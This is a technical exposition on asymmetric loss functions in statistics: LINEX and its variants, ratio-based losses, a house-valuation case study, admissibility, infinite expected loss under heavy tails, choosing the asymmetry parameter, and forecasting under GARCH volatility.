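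The size of a profit or loss matters to an investor. Suppose she pays a fixed price for an uncertain future sum, the state taxes profits at 50%, and she can deduct none of her losses. She keeps 50 cents of each dollar of profit but bears losses in full, so she should invest only if the expectile at level 1/3 is above the price. If the future sum is 0, 1 or 5 thousand dollars with the probabilities above, she should pay at most about $1,110 for it, although its mean is $1,600. If the state taxed profits and refunded losses at the same rate, she could compare the price with the mean instead.

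The investor's gains and losses are linear in money, yet her best threshold minimises a squared loss because she uses one estimate for many possible prices. If she estimates d and the sum turns out to be y, she makes the wrong decision at every price between y and d, each time losing an amount proportional to the price's distance from y. Over all these prices, her losses add up to (d − y)²/2, before the tax weights. The bettor also goes wrong at every threshold between y and d, but loses a fixed amount each time, so his total loss is proportional to |d − y|. Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every loss for which a given quantile is optimal is a weighted sum of the losses from such bets, and that the same holds for expectiles and the losses from such investments.

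### Exponential costs on both sides

Under LINEX, large errors in the cheaper direction have a nearly linear cost. That is wrong for a drug dose if too little can be as fatal as too much. Double LINEX, which Granger describes, adds two LINEX functions facing opposite ways:

L(Δ) = (e^{a₁Δ} − a₁Δ − 1) + (e^{−a₂Δ} + a₂Δ − 1), with a₁ > 0 and a₂ > 0

The loss grows exponentially in both directions, at a rate set by a₁ for overestimates and a₂ for underestimates. The best estimate satisfies

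a₁(e^{a₁d}E[e^{−a₁θ}] − 1) = a₂(e^{−a₂d}E[e^{a₂θ}] − 1)

Finding the estimate generally requires a computer. For a normal belief with a standard deviation of 10, LINEX with a = 0.1 puts the estimate 5 below the mean. Adding a second LINEX function with a₂ = 0.05 reduces that correction to about 3.4, because the loss now penalizes large underestimates heavily too.

When a₁ and a₂ both equal s, the loss is symmetric and there is an explicit solution:

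d = (1/2s) log(E[e^{sθ}]/E[e^{−sθ}])

This estimate is the midpoint between the two LINEX estimates for a = s and a = −s. For a normal belief, it equals the mean. For the three-point belief with s = 1, it is (0.63 + 3.65)/2 = 2.14, well above the mean of 1.6.

### Ratios for positive quantities

Prices, weights and waiting times cannot be negative, and the same absolute error in them can be trivial or serious depending on the true value. Helgerth and Christmann (2026), in *Ratio-based Loss Functions*, give the example of setting a dose by body weight. An error of 2 kg hardly matters for an 80 kg man, but recording an 8 kg child as 10 kg makes the dose 25% too high. Their survey covers losses that depend on the ratio r = d/θ of the estimate to the true value and are zero when r is 1. Multiplying both values by the same number leaves such a loss unchanged. No continuous function of the difference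 d − θ has this property, except the one that is always zero.

Businesses have used one ratio-based loss, the absolute percentage error |d − θ|/θ, for decades. In the surveys that *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* collects, 9% of respondents used it in 1982, and between 44% and 52% did in three surveys from 1995 to 2007. The share using squared error fell from 27% to between 6% and 10% over the same surveys. Percentage error is asymmetric because an underestimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100% wrong, while an overestimate can be wrong by any percentage. Most of its users probably did not choose it for this asymmetry.

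The percentage error is the absolute error multiplied by 1/θ, so the best estimate is the median after reweighting each possible value by 1/θ, which favours small values. Dividing by the estimate instead of the truth, as some forecasters do, reweights by θ and favours large values. The table shows the best estimates under several ratio-based losses when the unknown is 1, 2 or 10 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a mean of 4.1.

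| Loss, with r = d/θ | What it selects | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| \|r − 1\| (error relative to the truth) | Median after weighting by 1/θ | 1 |
| \|log r\| | Median | 2 |
| (log r)² | Geometric mean | 2.63 |
| r + 1/r − 2 | √(E[θ]/E[1/θ]) | 2.78 |
| \|1 − 1/r\| (error relative to the estimate) | Median after weighting by θ | 10 |

All five measure relative error in some sense, yet the forecasts that minimize them cover the whole range of possible values. A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows the harm this can do when nobody tells forecasters how they will be judged. Each day, a statistician who knew the process behind a volatile asset price gave the price's true mean as the forecast. An optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had by far the lowest percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest error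 relative to the forecast. For this process, expected percentage error falls as the forecast gets closer to zero.

The middle three losses in the table are ratio-symmetric, so an estimate of twice the true value is as bad as an estimate of half of it. For cases where one error is worse than the other, Helgerth and Christmann suggest multiplying the loss by τ for overestimates and by 1/τ for underestimates, which makes the loss from an overestimate τ² times the loss from an underestimate by the same factor. If the loss is r + 1/r − 2 and overestimates are weighted twice as heavily as underestimates, the best estimate in the example falls from 2.78 to about 2.25. Helgerth and Christmann also define a logarithmic pinball loss, which is two-slope linear loss applied to log r. It suits problems where the loss depends on the proportional error, but it selects the same quantile as two-slope loss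 in dollars with the same ratio of slopes, because the logarithm is an increasing function.

Any ratio-based loss is a difference-based loss in logarithms, because log r = log d − log θ, so some losses in the catalogue are less distinct than they look. The function r + 1/r − 2 is symmetric double LINEX with s = 1, applied to the error in the logarithm. It also equals 2[cosh(log r) − 1], and the survey lists cosh(log r) − 1 as a separate loss. LINEX with a = 1, applied to the same error, is Stein's loss, r − log r − 1.

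Helgerth and Christmann are mainly interested in fitting models, where it also helps if the loss is convex and has a bounded slope. Convexity keeps the fitting procedure from getting stuck in a false minimum, and a bounded slope limits how far one observation can pull the fit. They find that few ratio-based losses have both properties, but the logarithmic pinball loss does if the model predicts the logarithm of the quantity.

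### Homogeneity and the size of the correction

A loss is homogeneous if multiplying every error by a positive number s multiplies every loss by a factor that depends only on s:

L(sΔ) = h(s)L(Δ)

For two-slope linear loss h(s) is s, and for two-weight squared loss it is s². Both belong to a family whose loss is proportional to |Δ|ᵏ on each side, with h(s) = sᵏ. *The kth power expectile regression* uses this family to fit linear models. Under a homogeneous loss, if overvaluing a house by $1,000 is twice as bad as undervaluing it by $1,000, the same ratio must hold for errors of $100,000. LINEX is not homogeneous. Doubling an overestimate from aΔ = 1 to aΔ = 2 multiplies the loss by about 6.1, while doubling an underestimate from aΔ = −1 to aΔ = −2 multiplies it by about 3.1.

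This property determines how the correction depends on uncertainty. Suppose the belief always has the same shape, so that θ = m + σε, where m is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and the distribution of ε never changes. Write the estimate as d = m + kσ. The error is then σ(k − ε), and Granger points out that for a homogeneous loss

E[L(d − θ)] = h(σ)E[L(k − ε)]

The factor h(σ) does not depend on k, so the best k is the same for every σ, and the correction kσ is a fixed number of standard deviations. Under LINEX, the correction for a normal belief is instead proportional to the variance, because a wider belief puts more probability on errors large enough for the asymmetry to matter.

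A homogeneous loss is also easier to use, because the forecaster needs only the mean, the standard deviation and one constant, which she can estimate from past errors after dividing each by its standard deviation. Granger warns that with LINEX or double LINEX she has to specify the complete distribution.

Cain and Janssen tabulate the constant for normally distributed beliefs. It always shifts the estimate away from the costlier error. The table below gives its size for several cost ratios, along with the increase in expected loss from reporting the mean instead of the shifted estimate.

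| Ratio of costs | Linear: correction in standard deviations | Linear: extra loss at the mean | Squared: correction in standard deviations | Squared: extra loss at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 3% | 0.16 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.28 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 60% | 0.64 | 46% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 144% | 0.90 | 107% |

For the same cost ratio, the correction under linear loss is about one and a half times the correction under squared loss. Ignoring either correction is safe when one error is only slightly worse than the other, but not when it is five or ten times worse.

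### One estate agent and three curves

Cain and Janssen compared linear, squared and LINEX losses using data on 133 house sales from a single year. A real estate company active in that market helped them choose nine characteristics to explain the price, including age, floor area, garage size and driving time to the city centre. Their regression explained 74% of the variation in prices.

They also asked their estate agent for a prior. The agent could estimate typical values, and thought that an extra square metre added $500 to the price and an extra year of age took off $1,000. The sales data later gave $472.50 and $960. The agent could not think in covariances, so the researchers worked out correlations from tables of joint probabilities, which took a long time and, they admit, was imprecise. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with an almost uninformative prior.

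They then fitted the three curves to the agent's answers about the cost of hypothetical errors. On the linear curve, each dollar of overvaluation cost $1.465 and each dollar of undervaluation cost $0.993, a ratio of 1.475. The two weights on the squared curve had a ratio of 1.441. The previous section describes the fitted LINEX curve.

Finally, they valued two houses, one close to the sample average and the other smaller and newer, with no garage, fireplace or finished basement. All the corrections are downward because the agent considered overvaluation worse.

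| House and prior | Predictive mean | Linear | Squared | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, agent's prior | $111,195 | −$2,030 | −$1,211 | −$740 |
| Unusual, agent's prior | $86,876 | −$2,122 | −$1,266 | −$808 |
| Typical, vague prior | $110,074 | −$2,105 | −$1,256 | −$795 |
| Unusual, vague prior | $83,829 | −$2,385 | −$1,423 | −$1,021 |

With the agent's prior, the predictive variance is about 9% higher for the unusual house than for the typical one. The LINEX correction is also 9% larger, while the other two corrections, which are proportional to the standard deviation, are 4.5% larger.

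One agent's stated costs led to corrections that differ almost threefold across the columns, depending on which curve the researchers fitted to those costs. The fitted parameters show why. Each cell below gives the cost of an overvaluation, followed by the cost of an equal undervaluation.

| Size of error | Linear | Squared | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $11,700 / $7,900 | $4,500 / $3,100 | $3,900 / $3,500 |
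| $20,000 | $29,300 / $19,900 | $27,800 / $19,300 | $26,900 / $20,300 |
| $40,000 | $58,600 / $39,700 | $111,400 / $77,300 | $125,900 / $71,400 |

The curves nearly match for errors of $20,000. For errors of $8,000, the linear curve makes overvaluation almost 50% worse than undervaluation, while LINEX makes it only 12% worse. The regression's errors averaged about $6,400, so the best valuation depends mostly on a range where the curves differ. Cain and Janssen do not report which curve fitted the agent's answers best. The agent found all the corrections plausible, though the squared and LINEX ones seemed rather small.

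Correcting the valuation gained little. Reporting the plain predictive mean would have raised the expected loss by about 3% under the linear curve, 2% under the squared curve and 1% under LINEX. These small increases are consistent with the table of cost ratios for a ratio near 1.5. An agent who faced ruinous negligence claims would gain much more from the correction.

For the unusual house, the prior mattered more than the loss. Changing the prior moved the mean by $3,047, more than any correction in the table. Cain and Janssen describe their predictions as fairly insensitive to the prior, which is reasonable for the typical house, where changing it moved the mean by $1,121.

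With gains this small, correcting by the wrong curve can be worse than not correcting. If the agent's costs follow the LINEX curve, lowering the typical valuation by the linear curve's $2,030 raises the expected loss about $96 above its minimum, whereas reporting the mean raises it by only $32. The opposite mistake is milder, because if the linear curve is right, the LINEX correction of $740 leaves the expected loss about 1% above its minimum, compared with 3% for reporting the mean. An agent unsure of the curve is therefore better off making the smaller correction.

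## When LINEX estimates work and when they break down

So far, the case for correcting an estimate has been that the corrected figure has the lower expected loss if the probabilities are right. A stricter test is whether the correction also lowers the average loss over repeated samples, whatever the true value is. It does when the measurements are normally distributed and the variance is known. But people rarely know the variance, and allowing for that can make the expected loss infinite for every possible estimate.

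### Why the sample mean is inadmissible

Take n independent normal measurements with unknown mean θ and known variance σ². Their sample mean, x̄, varies around θ with variance σ²/n. Consider every rule that reports x̄ + c for some constant c. Completing the square, as in the earlier derivation, shows that e^{aΔ} averages e^{ac + S}, where S = a²σ²/2n. With b = 1, the risk is therefore

R = e^{ac + S} − ac − 1

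The true mean has dropped out, so each rule has the same risk wherever θ lies. The plain sample mean has c = 0 and risk e^S − 1. The slope with respect to c is zero when ac = −S, which gives c = −aσ²/2n and a risk of S. Since e^S is greater than 1 + S for every positive S, the corrected mean has the lower risk for every true mean:

risk of x̄: e^{a²σ²/2n} − 1  
risk of x̄ − aσ²/2n: a²σ²/2n

Zellner proved that the sample mean is inadmissible under LINEX, and he found the same for a single least-squares regression coefficient. The sample mean of normal data is admissible under squared error, but it overshoots and undershoots equally often and by equal amounts, which is a drawback if one of those errors does more harm.

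Zellner adds that the correction still wins when the forecaster has to plug in an estimate of the variance, s². That is nearly right. If s² has ν degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients), the risk becomes

e^S(1 + 2S/ν)^{−ν/2} + S − 1

When ν is 2 or more, the plug-in rule's risk is below e^S − 1, the risk with no correction, for every S. When ν = 1 (two measurements and one fitted mean), it is slightly above e^S − 1 if S is small, because s² is then too erratic to be worth using. With S = 0.5 and ν = 10, the plug-in rule's risk is 0.524, compared with 0.5 if the variance were known and 0.649 with no correction.

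### What later work settled

The obvious next question was which other rules survive. For a normal mean, consider the linear rules wx̄ + d. Someone whose prior is normal with mean m has the LINEX estimate

wx̄ + (1 − w)m − awσ²/2n

with w between 0 and 1. Choosing m suitably gives any constant d, so every linear rule with w strictly between 0 and 1 is the unique Bayes estimate for some prior, and is therefore admissible. Rojo and others completed the picture in the late 1980s. Among the rules with w = 1, only Zellner's corrected mean is admissible. This is a weak endorsement, since "halve the sample mean and add 1,000" is admissible too.

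Tanaka (2012), in *Admissibility under the LINEX loss function in non-regular case*, moved beyond linear rules. One example uses a sample drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 that starts at an unknown θ. The smallest and largest observations confine θ to a short range. With a flat prior, the LINEX estimate is computed from the average of e^{−aθ} over that range, and Tanaka shows that no other rule in a broad class with finite risk dominates it. If the observations run from 0.3 to 0.9, θ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and for a = 5 the estimate is about 0.07 instead of the midpoint, 0.10.

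*Improved estimation of differential entropy of a multivariate Gaussian distribution* (2026) studies how to estimate the logarithm of the determinant of a covariance matrix, which determines the entropy of a multivariate normal distribution. It shows that under LINEX a standard flat prior gives the best estimator among those that respect changes of units and origin.

In *Estimating location parameters of several exponential distributions with ordered restriction*, Bajpai, Patra and Kayal (2025) study products with a guaranteed failure-free period followed by an exponentially distributed extra life. The shortest lifetime in a sample always overstates the guarantee, so the best simple rule subtracts a fraction of the total extra life. They assume that the order of the products' average extra lives is known, but not their values, and work out the range of fractions that could be best under that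 order. If the simple rule's fraction is outside this range, they move it to the nearest end, and they prove that this never raises the risk.

In their simulations, which used 50,000 samples, most of the gain comes from the simple correction. For two products, with five observations of each and an asymmetry parameter of 1, it cuts the risk by about 43% compared with reporting the shortest lifetime. Knowing the order of the average extra lives then cuts the remaining risk by at most about 2% for one product and 4% for the other. The abstract's "significant improvement" is a fair description of the correction but a generous one of the gain from knowing the order.

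### Estimates converge but forecasts do not

With more data, the correction to an estimate shrinks towards zero, but the correction to a forecast does not, because the forecast variance here, σ²(1 + 1/n), never falls below σ². The table shows how much each correction reduces risk when a is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Measurements | Correction to the estimated mean | Risk saved | Correction to the forecast | Risk saved |
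|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 23% | 10 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 5.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 5.05 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.02% | 5.005 | 23% |

The pattern in the second column is not special to normal data. For independent observations, the second-order expansion in *Invariant Measures as Estimators* reduces to

LINEX estimate − posterior mean ≈ −a/(2nI)

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about θ. For a normal mean I is 1/σ², which gives back Zellner's correction. The standard error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the correction becomes small even compared with the remaining uncertainty.

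*Bayesian Loss Robustness of Exponential Models* (Harrouche, Fellag and Atil, 2024) gives an exact formula for the LINEX estimate of a product's failure rate from exponentially distributed lifetimes, which we can use to check the expansion. If 50 lifetimes add up to 50 years and the prior is vague, the posterior mean is 1 failure a year. The expansion gives corrections to this mean of 0.010 for a = 1 and 0.050 for a = 5, while the exact corrections are 0.0099 and 0.047.

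Some large-sample theory suggests otherwise because it applies the loss to √n times the error. Requadt, Li and Munk (2025), in *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions*, point out that this changes the estimator unless the loss is homogeneous, which LINEX is not. Rescaling the error amounts to letting a grow with √n, so the correction shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. That would make sense if errors became more expensive as data accumulated, but a town's legal costs do not depend on how many sales its assessor has studied.

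Both theories also rule out by assumption the problem discussed in the next section. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* confines the parameter to a bounded region, and Requadt and colleagues require the expected loss to be finite before any data arrive.

### When every estimate has infinite expected loss

In an ordinary regression the forecaster has to estimate the variance along with the coefficients. For any given variance her forecast distribution is normal. Averaging over the variances that the data leave possible turns it into Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal near the centre but has heavier tails. Far from its mean m, its density falls only as a power of the distance:

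density ∝ |y − m|^{−(ν+1)}

The LINEX forecast requires the average of e^{−ay}. When a is positive, e^{−ay} grows exponentially as y goes towards minus infinity. If the probability density of y shrinks only as a power of distance in that direction, it cannot offset this growth, and the average is infinite. The expected loss from reporting d is e^{ad} times this average, minus a finite amount, so it is infinite however low d is. The formula for d* then gives a forecast of minus infinity.

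The same thing is visible in the variance. For a given variance v, the average of e^{−ay} is proportional to e^{a²v/2}. The posterior distribution of the variance has a power tail, so the probability of a very large variance falls more slowly than e^{a²v/2} grows.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this, since even a million observations leave a t distribution, but it moves the problem further from the mean. As y decreases from the mean, the product of e^{−ay} and the density first falls, then starts to rise again roughly (ν + 1)/a below the mean. In the house-price regression with 133 sales and the estate agent's value of a, that point is about $5.8 million below the mean, at a price of around minus $5.7 million, so the integral is infinite only because of prices that cannot occur.

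Whether the exponential average is finite depends on only one tail of the distribution. If θ cannot be negative and a is positive, e^{−aθ} never exceeds 1, so its average is finite. If underestimates are penalized more heavily, as when estimating a river's crest, the upper tail matters, and the river's height may have no obvious limit. Exponential tails are the borderline case. In Bajpai and colleagues' problem, the best simple rule exists only if the asymmetry parameter is smaller than the sample size.

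Heavy tails can also have sources other than an unknown variance. In *Local asymptotic minimax risk bounds*, Bhattacharya and Basu (2006) derive a lower bound on any estimator's worst-case risk near the truth in large samples. Under LINEX, with suitably rescaled errors, the bound is the average of ba²/(2W), where W measures how informative the sample turned out to be. In ordinary samples, W converges to a constant. In an explosive time series, where each value is a multiple of the last plus noise and the multiple exceeds 1 in size, W stays random and can be close to zero. Bhattacharya and Basu write that LINEX satisfies their main conditions, but 1/W has an infinite average in both of their illustrative examples, so the bound is infinite too.

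This problem is easy to miss. *Bayesian Estimators of the Location Parameter of the Normal Distribution*, by van Niekerk and Bekker, arrives at this same t distribution but describes the required average as "unknown", although it is known to be infinite. The paper replaces the average with a finite quantity computed from the sample and tests the resulting estimator in 10,000 simulations, but it scores the estimator by squared error, which cannot show whether it does well under LINEX.

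Simulation can also hide the problem. A common way to compute a LINEX estimate is to draw thousands of values from the posterior and average e^{−aθ} over them. A finite number of draws always has a finite average, so the simulation produces an estimate even when none exists. The value it produces then depends on the most extreme draw.

### Comparing the remedies

If a forecast follows a Student's t distribution with mean 100, scale 10 and 10 degrees of freedom, and a is 0.1, the LINEX estimate is not finite. Each of the following fixes gives a finite estimate.

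| Repair | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Plug in the estimated variance, 100 | 95.0 |
| Use a normal distribution with the t distribution's variance, 125 | 93.8 |
| Cut the distribution off at 0 | 92.8 |
| Cut it off at −100 | 90.1 |
| Cut it off at −200 | 52.5 |
| Bounded LINEX with b = 1 and a ceiling of 100 | 93.8 |
| Bounded LINEX with b = 1 and a ceiling of 10 | 95.3 |
| Divide the error by the unknown standard deviation | 95.1 |

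Plugging in a single value for the variance ignores the possibility that the true variance is much larger. Zellner's result is still a good argument for doing so, because for any fixed true variance the plug-in rule has finite risk and, with two or more degrees of freedom, beats the uncorrected forecast. The rule can still have infinite average risk under a heavy-tailed belief about the variance, because its risk rises so steeply as the variance grows.

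For their house prices, Cain and Janssen replaced the t distribution with a normal distribution of the same variance. This keeps some of the uncertainty about the variance but discards the heavy tail. The approximation requires more than two degrees of freedom, because otherwise the t distribution has no finite variance to match. It is harmless with 123 degrees of freedom and mild asymmetry.

Truncation is the most principled repair if the limit is real, as zero is for a price. It is the most dangerous if the forecaster instead picks a distant limit so as not to interfere with the data, because that limit then determines the answer. Only about one billionth of the probability lies below −100, yet moving the cut-off from −100 to −200 lowers the forecast by almost 38.

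Bounding the loss tackles the assumption that caused the trouble, which is that costs grow exponentially for ever. Bhattacharya and Basu do this inside their proofs by replacing the loss with a fixed ceiling wherever it would exceed it. A smoother version is BLINEX, short for bounded LINEX, which Wen and Levy proposed in 2001. If L is the ordinary LINEX loss,

BLINEX = L/(1 + λL), with λ > 0

The bounded LINEX loss is nearly the same as L for small errors and levels off at 1/λ for large ones, so its expected value lies between 0 and 1/λ for any distribution. *Bayesian sample size determination for the bounded linex loss function* (Pettit and Islam, 2013) gives this as the main advantage of the bounded loss, and uses it to decide how many observations to collect.

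BLINEX is harder to compute with than LINEX and adds a third parameter. It has no simple formula for the best estimate. It is also not convex, so the expected loss can have several local minima. The scale b, which never affects a LINEX estimate, does affect a BLINEX estimate. BLINEX also assigns hardly more loss to a disaster than to a very bad error. This is probably more accurate than LINEX for an assessor, because the cost of one appeal is limited, but it could be a serious mistake for a dam or a drug dose.

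The last fix follows Bajpai and colleagues in measuring errors in standard deviations. This keeps the expected loss finite in the t example, because a huge variance makes large errors more likely but also shrinks them when they are measured this way. But the loss is no longer in money. A $20,000 overvaluation counts for less in a town with erratic prices, even though the owner's appeal costs that town just as much.

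Apart from the arbitrary cut-offs, the repairs agree to within about 2.5, a quarter of the scale. In cases like this, plugging in the variance is good enough. If the repairs disagree badly, the answer depends on very rare outcomes, which is a reason to question whether LINEX describes their cost at all.

### Choosing the asymmetry parameter

These calculations all need a value of a, and copying one from another study is risky because a depends on the units. The estate agent's 0.0000212 per dollar is 0.212 per $10,000. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (Dixit, Holan and Wikle, 2024) uses −0.6 and −1.1 and plots house values in units of $10,000. If the paper also fits its model in those units, these values are about three and five times the agent's in size. If −0.6 were applied to prices in dollars, the forecast would be practically the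 highest price possible under the model.

The most direct way to choose a is to ask an expert, since a is supposed to describe costs. One comparison of costs fixes a, and a second comparison at a different error size tests it. Dixit and colleagues consider elicitation excellent where the knowledge exists, but it often doesn't, so they look for a way to choose a from data.

The LINEX parameter a can't be chosen by trying many values and keeping the one with the smallest loss. For any fixed error, the loss shrinks to zero as a approaches zero, so the search always ends near zero, whatever the costs of the errors are. Dividing the loss by a² doesn't fix this, because the loss from an underestimate then keeps falling as a grows, and the search can move toward ever larger values. Losses computed with different values of a are not on a common scale, so the smallest loss need not mean the lowest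 cost.

Another suggestion is to choose *a* so that the forecast matches a given quantile, such as the 80th percentile. This is easy when the user's belief is normally distributed, but the user could then have reported the quantile directly. Dixit and colleagues object that this method sets the asymmetry to fit a chosen forecast, when the asymmetry should determine the forecast.

They adopt a rule that Jayasinghe and colleagues proposed for regression in 2022. For each a, it computes a power ratio from the prediction errors:

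Ψ(a) = (RMSE⁺ × R⁺)^{R⁻} × (RMSE⁻ × R⁻)^{R⁺}

R⁺ and R⁻ are the shares of overestimates and underestimates, and RMSE⁺ and RMSE⁻ are their root-mean-square sizes. The user plots Ψ against a and looks for an elbow, beyond which increasing the asymmetry removes few more errors of the unwanted kind.

Dixit and colleagues tried this on the typical value of a three-bedroom home in each of New Jersey's 21 counties in April 2018. They took the perspective of a seller, for whom underestimates cost more, so a is negative. When the model used only the counties' locations, the plot had an elbow at a value of a so extreme that the predictions would have been far too high. After they added household income, migration and building permits, the plot had two elbows, at −0.6 and −1.1. The first put the predictions at about the 85th percentile of the posterior on average, and the second at about the 99th.

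That is a large difference for a seller, and the method gives no way to tell which elbow is right. The rule also doesn't account for the cost of errors. A seller who can wait a year and one who must move next week would get the same a, yet adding household income and the other variables to the model changed it. The power ratio can limit how biased a set of predictions becomes, but it cannot replace knowing what the errors cost.

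The exact value of a matters little when aσ is around 1 or less. For a normal belief with a standard deviation σ of 10 and a true a of 0.1, using half that value raises the expected loss by 7% and using double raises it by 21%. When aσ is large, it is safer to overstate the asymmetry than to understate it. With the same standard deviation and a true a of 0.3, halving a raises the expected loss by 139% and doubling it raises the loss by 78%.

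Harrouche and colleagues propose a formal check that lets *a* vary over an interval and computes the range of the posterior expected loss. They treat a small range as a sign of robustness. In their example, with 50 lifetimes totaling 49.97 and *a* running from 1 to 5, the range under a vague prior is about 0.22. They then look for priors that reduce this range and find one that lowers it to 0.05.

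Judging sensitivity by the range of expected loss goes wrong in two ways. Expected loss rises with the LINEX parameter a even for the best possible estimate, so a wide range need not mean the decision is sensitive. And the prior that makes the range small does so by outweighing the data. The lifetimes were simulated with a true failure rate of 1, but under that prior the posterior mean is only 0.46.

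A simpler check is to compute the LINEX estimate at both ends of the interval for *a*. The estimate always falls as *a* rises, so these two values bound all the estimates in between. Under the vague prior they are 0.99 and 0.95, a small difference compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.14. The choice of *a* therefore hardly matters here, and the original prior was fine.

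## Forecasting when uncertainty changes over time

When the forecaster's belief is normal with variance σ², the best LINEX forecast is aσ²/2 below the mean. So far σ² has been fixed, but uncertainty about share prices, inflation or a company's earnings rises and falls. A forecaster who always adds the same constant, as Granger proposed in 1969, will then correct too much at some times and too little at others.

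### The mean plus a moving correction

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, extended Granger's result to a changing variance. Write μₜ and vₜ for the mean and variance of a future outcome y, given everything the forecaster knows at time t. Their first proposition assumes that y is normal given that information, and that the loss depends only on the error. The best forecast is then

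dₜ = μₜ + cₜ

where the correction cₜ depends only on the loss function and on vₜ.

To prove it, split the outcome into its mean and a surprise, y = μₜ + x, and write the forecast as μₜ + c. The error is

(μₜ + c) − (μₜ + x) = c − x

The mean μₜ cancels, so the forecaster only has to choose c for a normal surprise with mean 0 and variance vₜ.

The second proposition drops the normality assumption, and the same proof works. The correction then depends on the whole shape of the surprise's distribution, including its skewness (how lopsided it is) and the weight of its tails. Both propositions assume that the loss depends only on the error. Under a ratio-based loss, the mean does not cancel, so the correction can also depend on the level of the series.

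Asymmetry does not always call for a correction. Diebold (2014), in *A Mind-Blowing Optimal Prediction Result*, points out that the mean is the best forecast for every distribution under a whole family of losses, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman, and that many of them are highly asymmetric. One example is

e^d(e^{−Δ} + Δ − 1)

This loss is LINEX with a = −1, multiplied by e^d. LINEX alone would push the optimal forecast above the mean, but the multiplier makes every error more costly as the forecast rises. The two effects cancel, so the optimal forecast is the mean. Because this loss depends on the forecast as well as the error, the propositions don't apply to it.

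Under ordinary LINEX, the correction for a normal outcome is cₜ = −avₜ/2. (Christoffersen and Diebold subtract the forecast from the outcome, so theirs has a plus sign.)

Uncertainty can also change on a schedule. In *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?* (2008), Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann consider analysts who forecast a company's annual earnings month by month. An analyst who forecasts too low may lose access to executives, or her employer may lose banking business, so a is negative and the best forecast is above the mean. If earnings follow a random walk, in which each month adds an independent shock, the variance and the bias are both proportional to the number of months left.

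For companies in the Dow Jones index, the standard deviation of analysts' errors fell from 12 cents a share twelve months ahead to less than 3 cents one month ahead. If a is fixed, LINEX implies that the bias shrinks to less than a sixteenth of its original size. The upward bias disappeared, but some forecasts at short horizons were slightly too low. LINEX with a fixed a cannot explain that, because the bias it implies shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Aiolfi and colleagues suggest that analysts late in the year want to issue forecasts that companies can easily beat, which would mean that their loss function changes as well as their uncertainty.

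### A moving forecast for an unpredictable series

Daily share returns are hard to predict, but the size of price moves is not. Large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. The standard model of this clustering is GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. "Heteroskedasticity" means the variance is not constant, and "autoregressive conditional" means it depends on the recent past. Robert Engle introduced the original ARCH model in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev generalized it in 1986.

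In the simplest version, the variance for the next period is a weighted average of the long-run variance, v̄, the variance forecast for the current period, and the square of the current surprise:

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − α − β)v̄ + βvₜ + αxₜ²

In this formula, vₜ is the variance that applies to the surprise xₜ. Engle, in *GARCH 101*, gives the example of a trader who knows that the long-run standard deviation of daily returns is 1%. Yesterday he forecast a standard deviation of 2% for today, and today's surprise was 3%. Engle uses weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, which are typical of daily data. The new variance is

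0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 9 = 4.34

and the new standard deviation is about 2.08%.

Suppose the mean return is always zero. The returns are then white noise, meaning past returns are uncorrelated with the next one. Under squared error, the best forecast is zero every day. Under LINEX with a = 1 per percentage point, the best forecast is −0.5% on a day of average variance and −2.17% after the trader's turbulent day. In their 1994 working paper of the same title, Christoffersen and Diebold call such a series "non-trivially forecastable under asymmetric loss". The forecaster lowers her forecast because a large overestimate has become more likely, even though she has learned nothing about whether the price will rise.

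This makes the errors of the best forecast partly predictable. The forecast is too low by avₜ/2 on average, and this gap persists because the variance is persistent. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, derive the resulting covariance between successive errors. With the trader's weights and a = 1, their formula implies a correlation of about 0.10, although the returns are uncorrelated.

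### When a constant correction is worse than none

Christoffersen and Diebold compare three LINEX forecasts of a normal outcome. One uses the current variance, one uses a constant correction based on the average variance, and one is the plain mean. Their expected losses are

full correction: ba²v/2  
constant correction: b(e^{a²(v − v̄)/2} + a²v̄/2 − 1)  
plain mean: b(e^{a²v/2} − 1)

The table takes a, b and the average variance to be 1. Its last row is the day after the trader's 3% surprise.

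| Current variance | Full correction | Constant correction | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.279 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.72 |
| 4.34 | 2.17 | 4.81 | 7.76 |

At a variance of 0.1, the constant correction of 0.5 has almost three times the expected loss of forecasting the mean with no correction. The best correction is only 0.05, so the mean is too high by 0.05, while the constant correction makes the forecast too low by 0.45. The extra expected loss from any forecast is the LINEX loss of its difference from the best one. At a variance of 0.5, the two forecasts differ from the best one by the same amount in opposite directions, and the mean does slightly worse because it is too high. The mean has the lower expected loss only when the variance is below about 0.48.

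How far the variance must fall before the mean beats the constant correction depends on the loss. Christoffersen and Diebold find the same pattern under two-slope linear loss, but there, with a cost ratio of three to one, the variance must fall to about 21% of its average.

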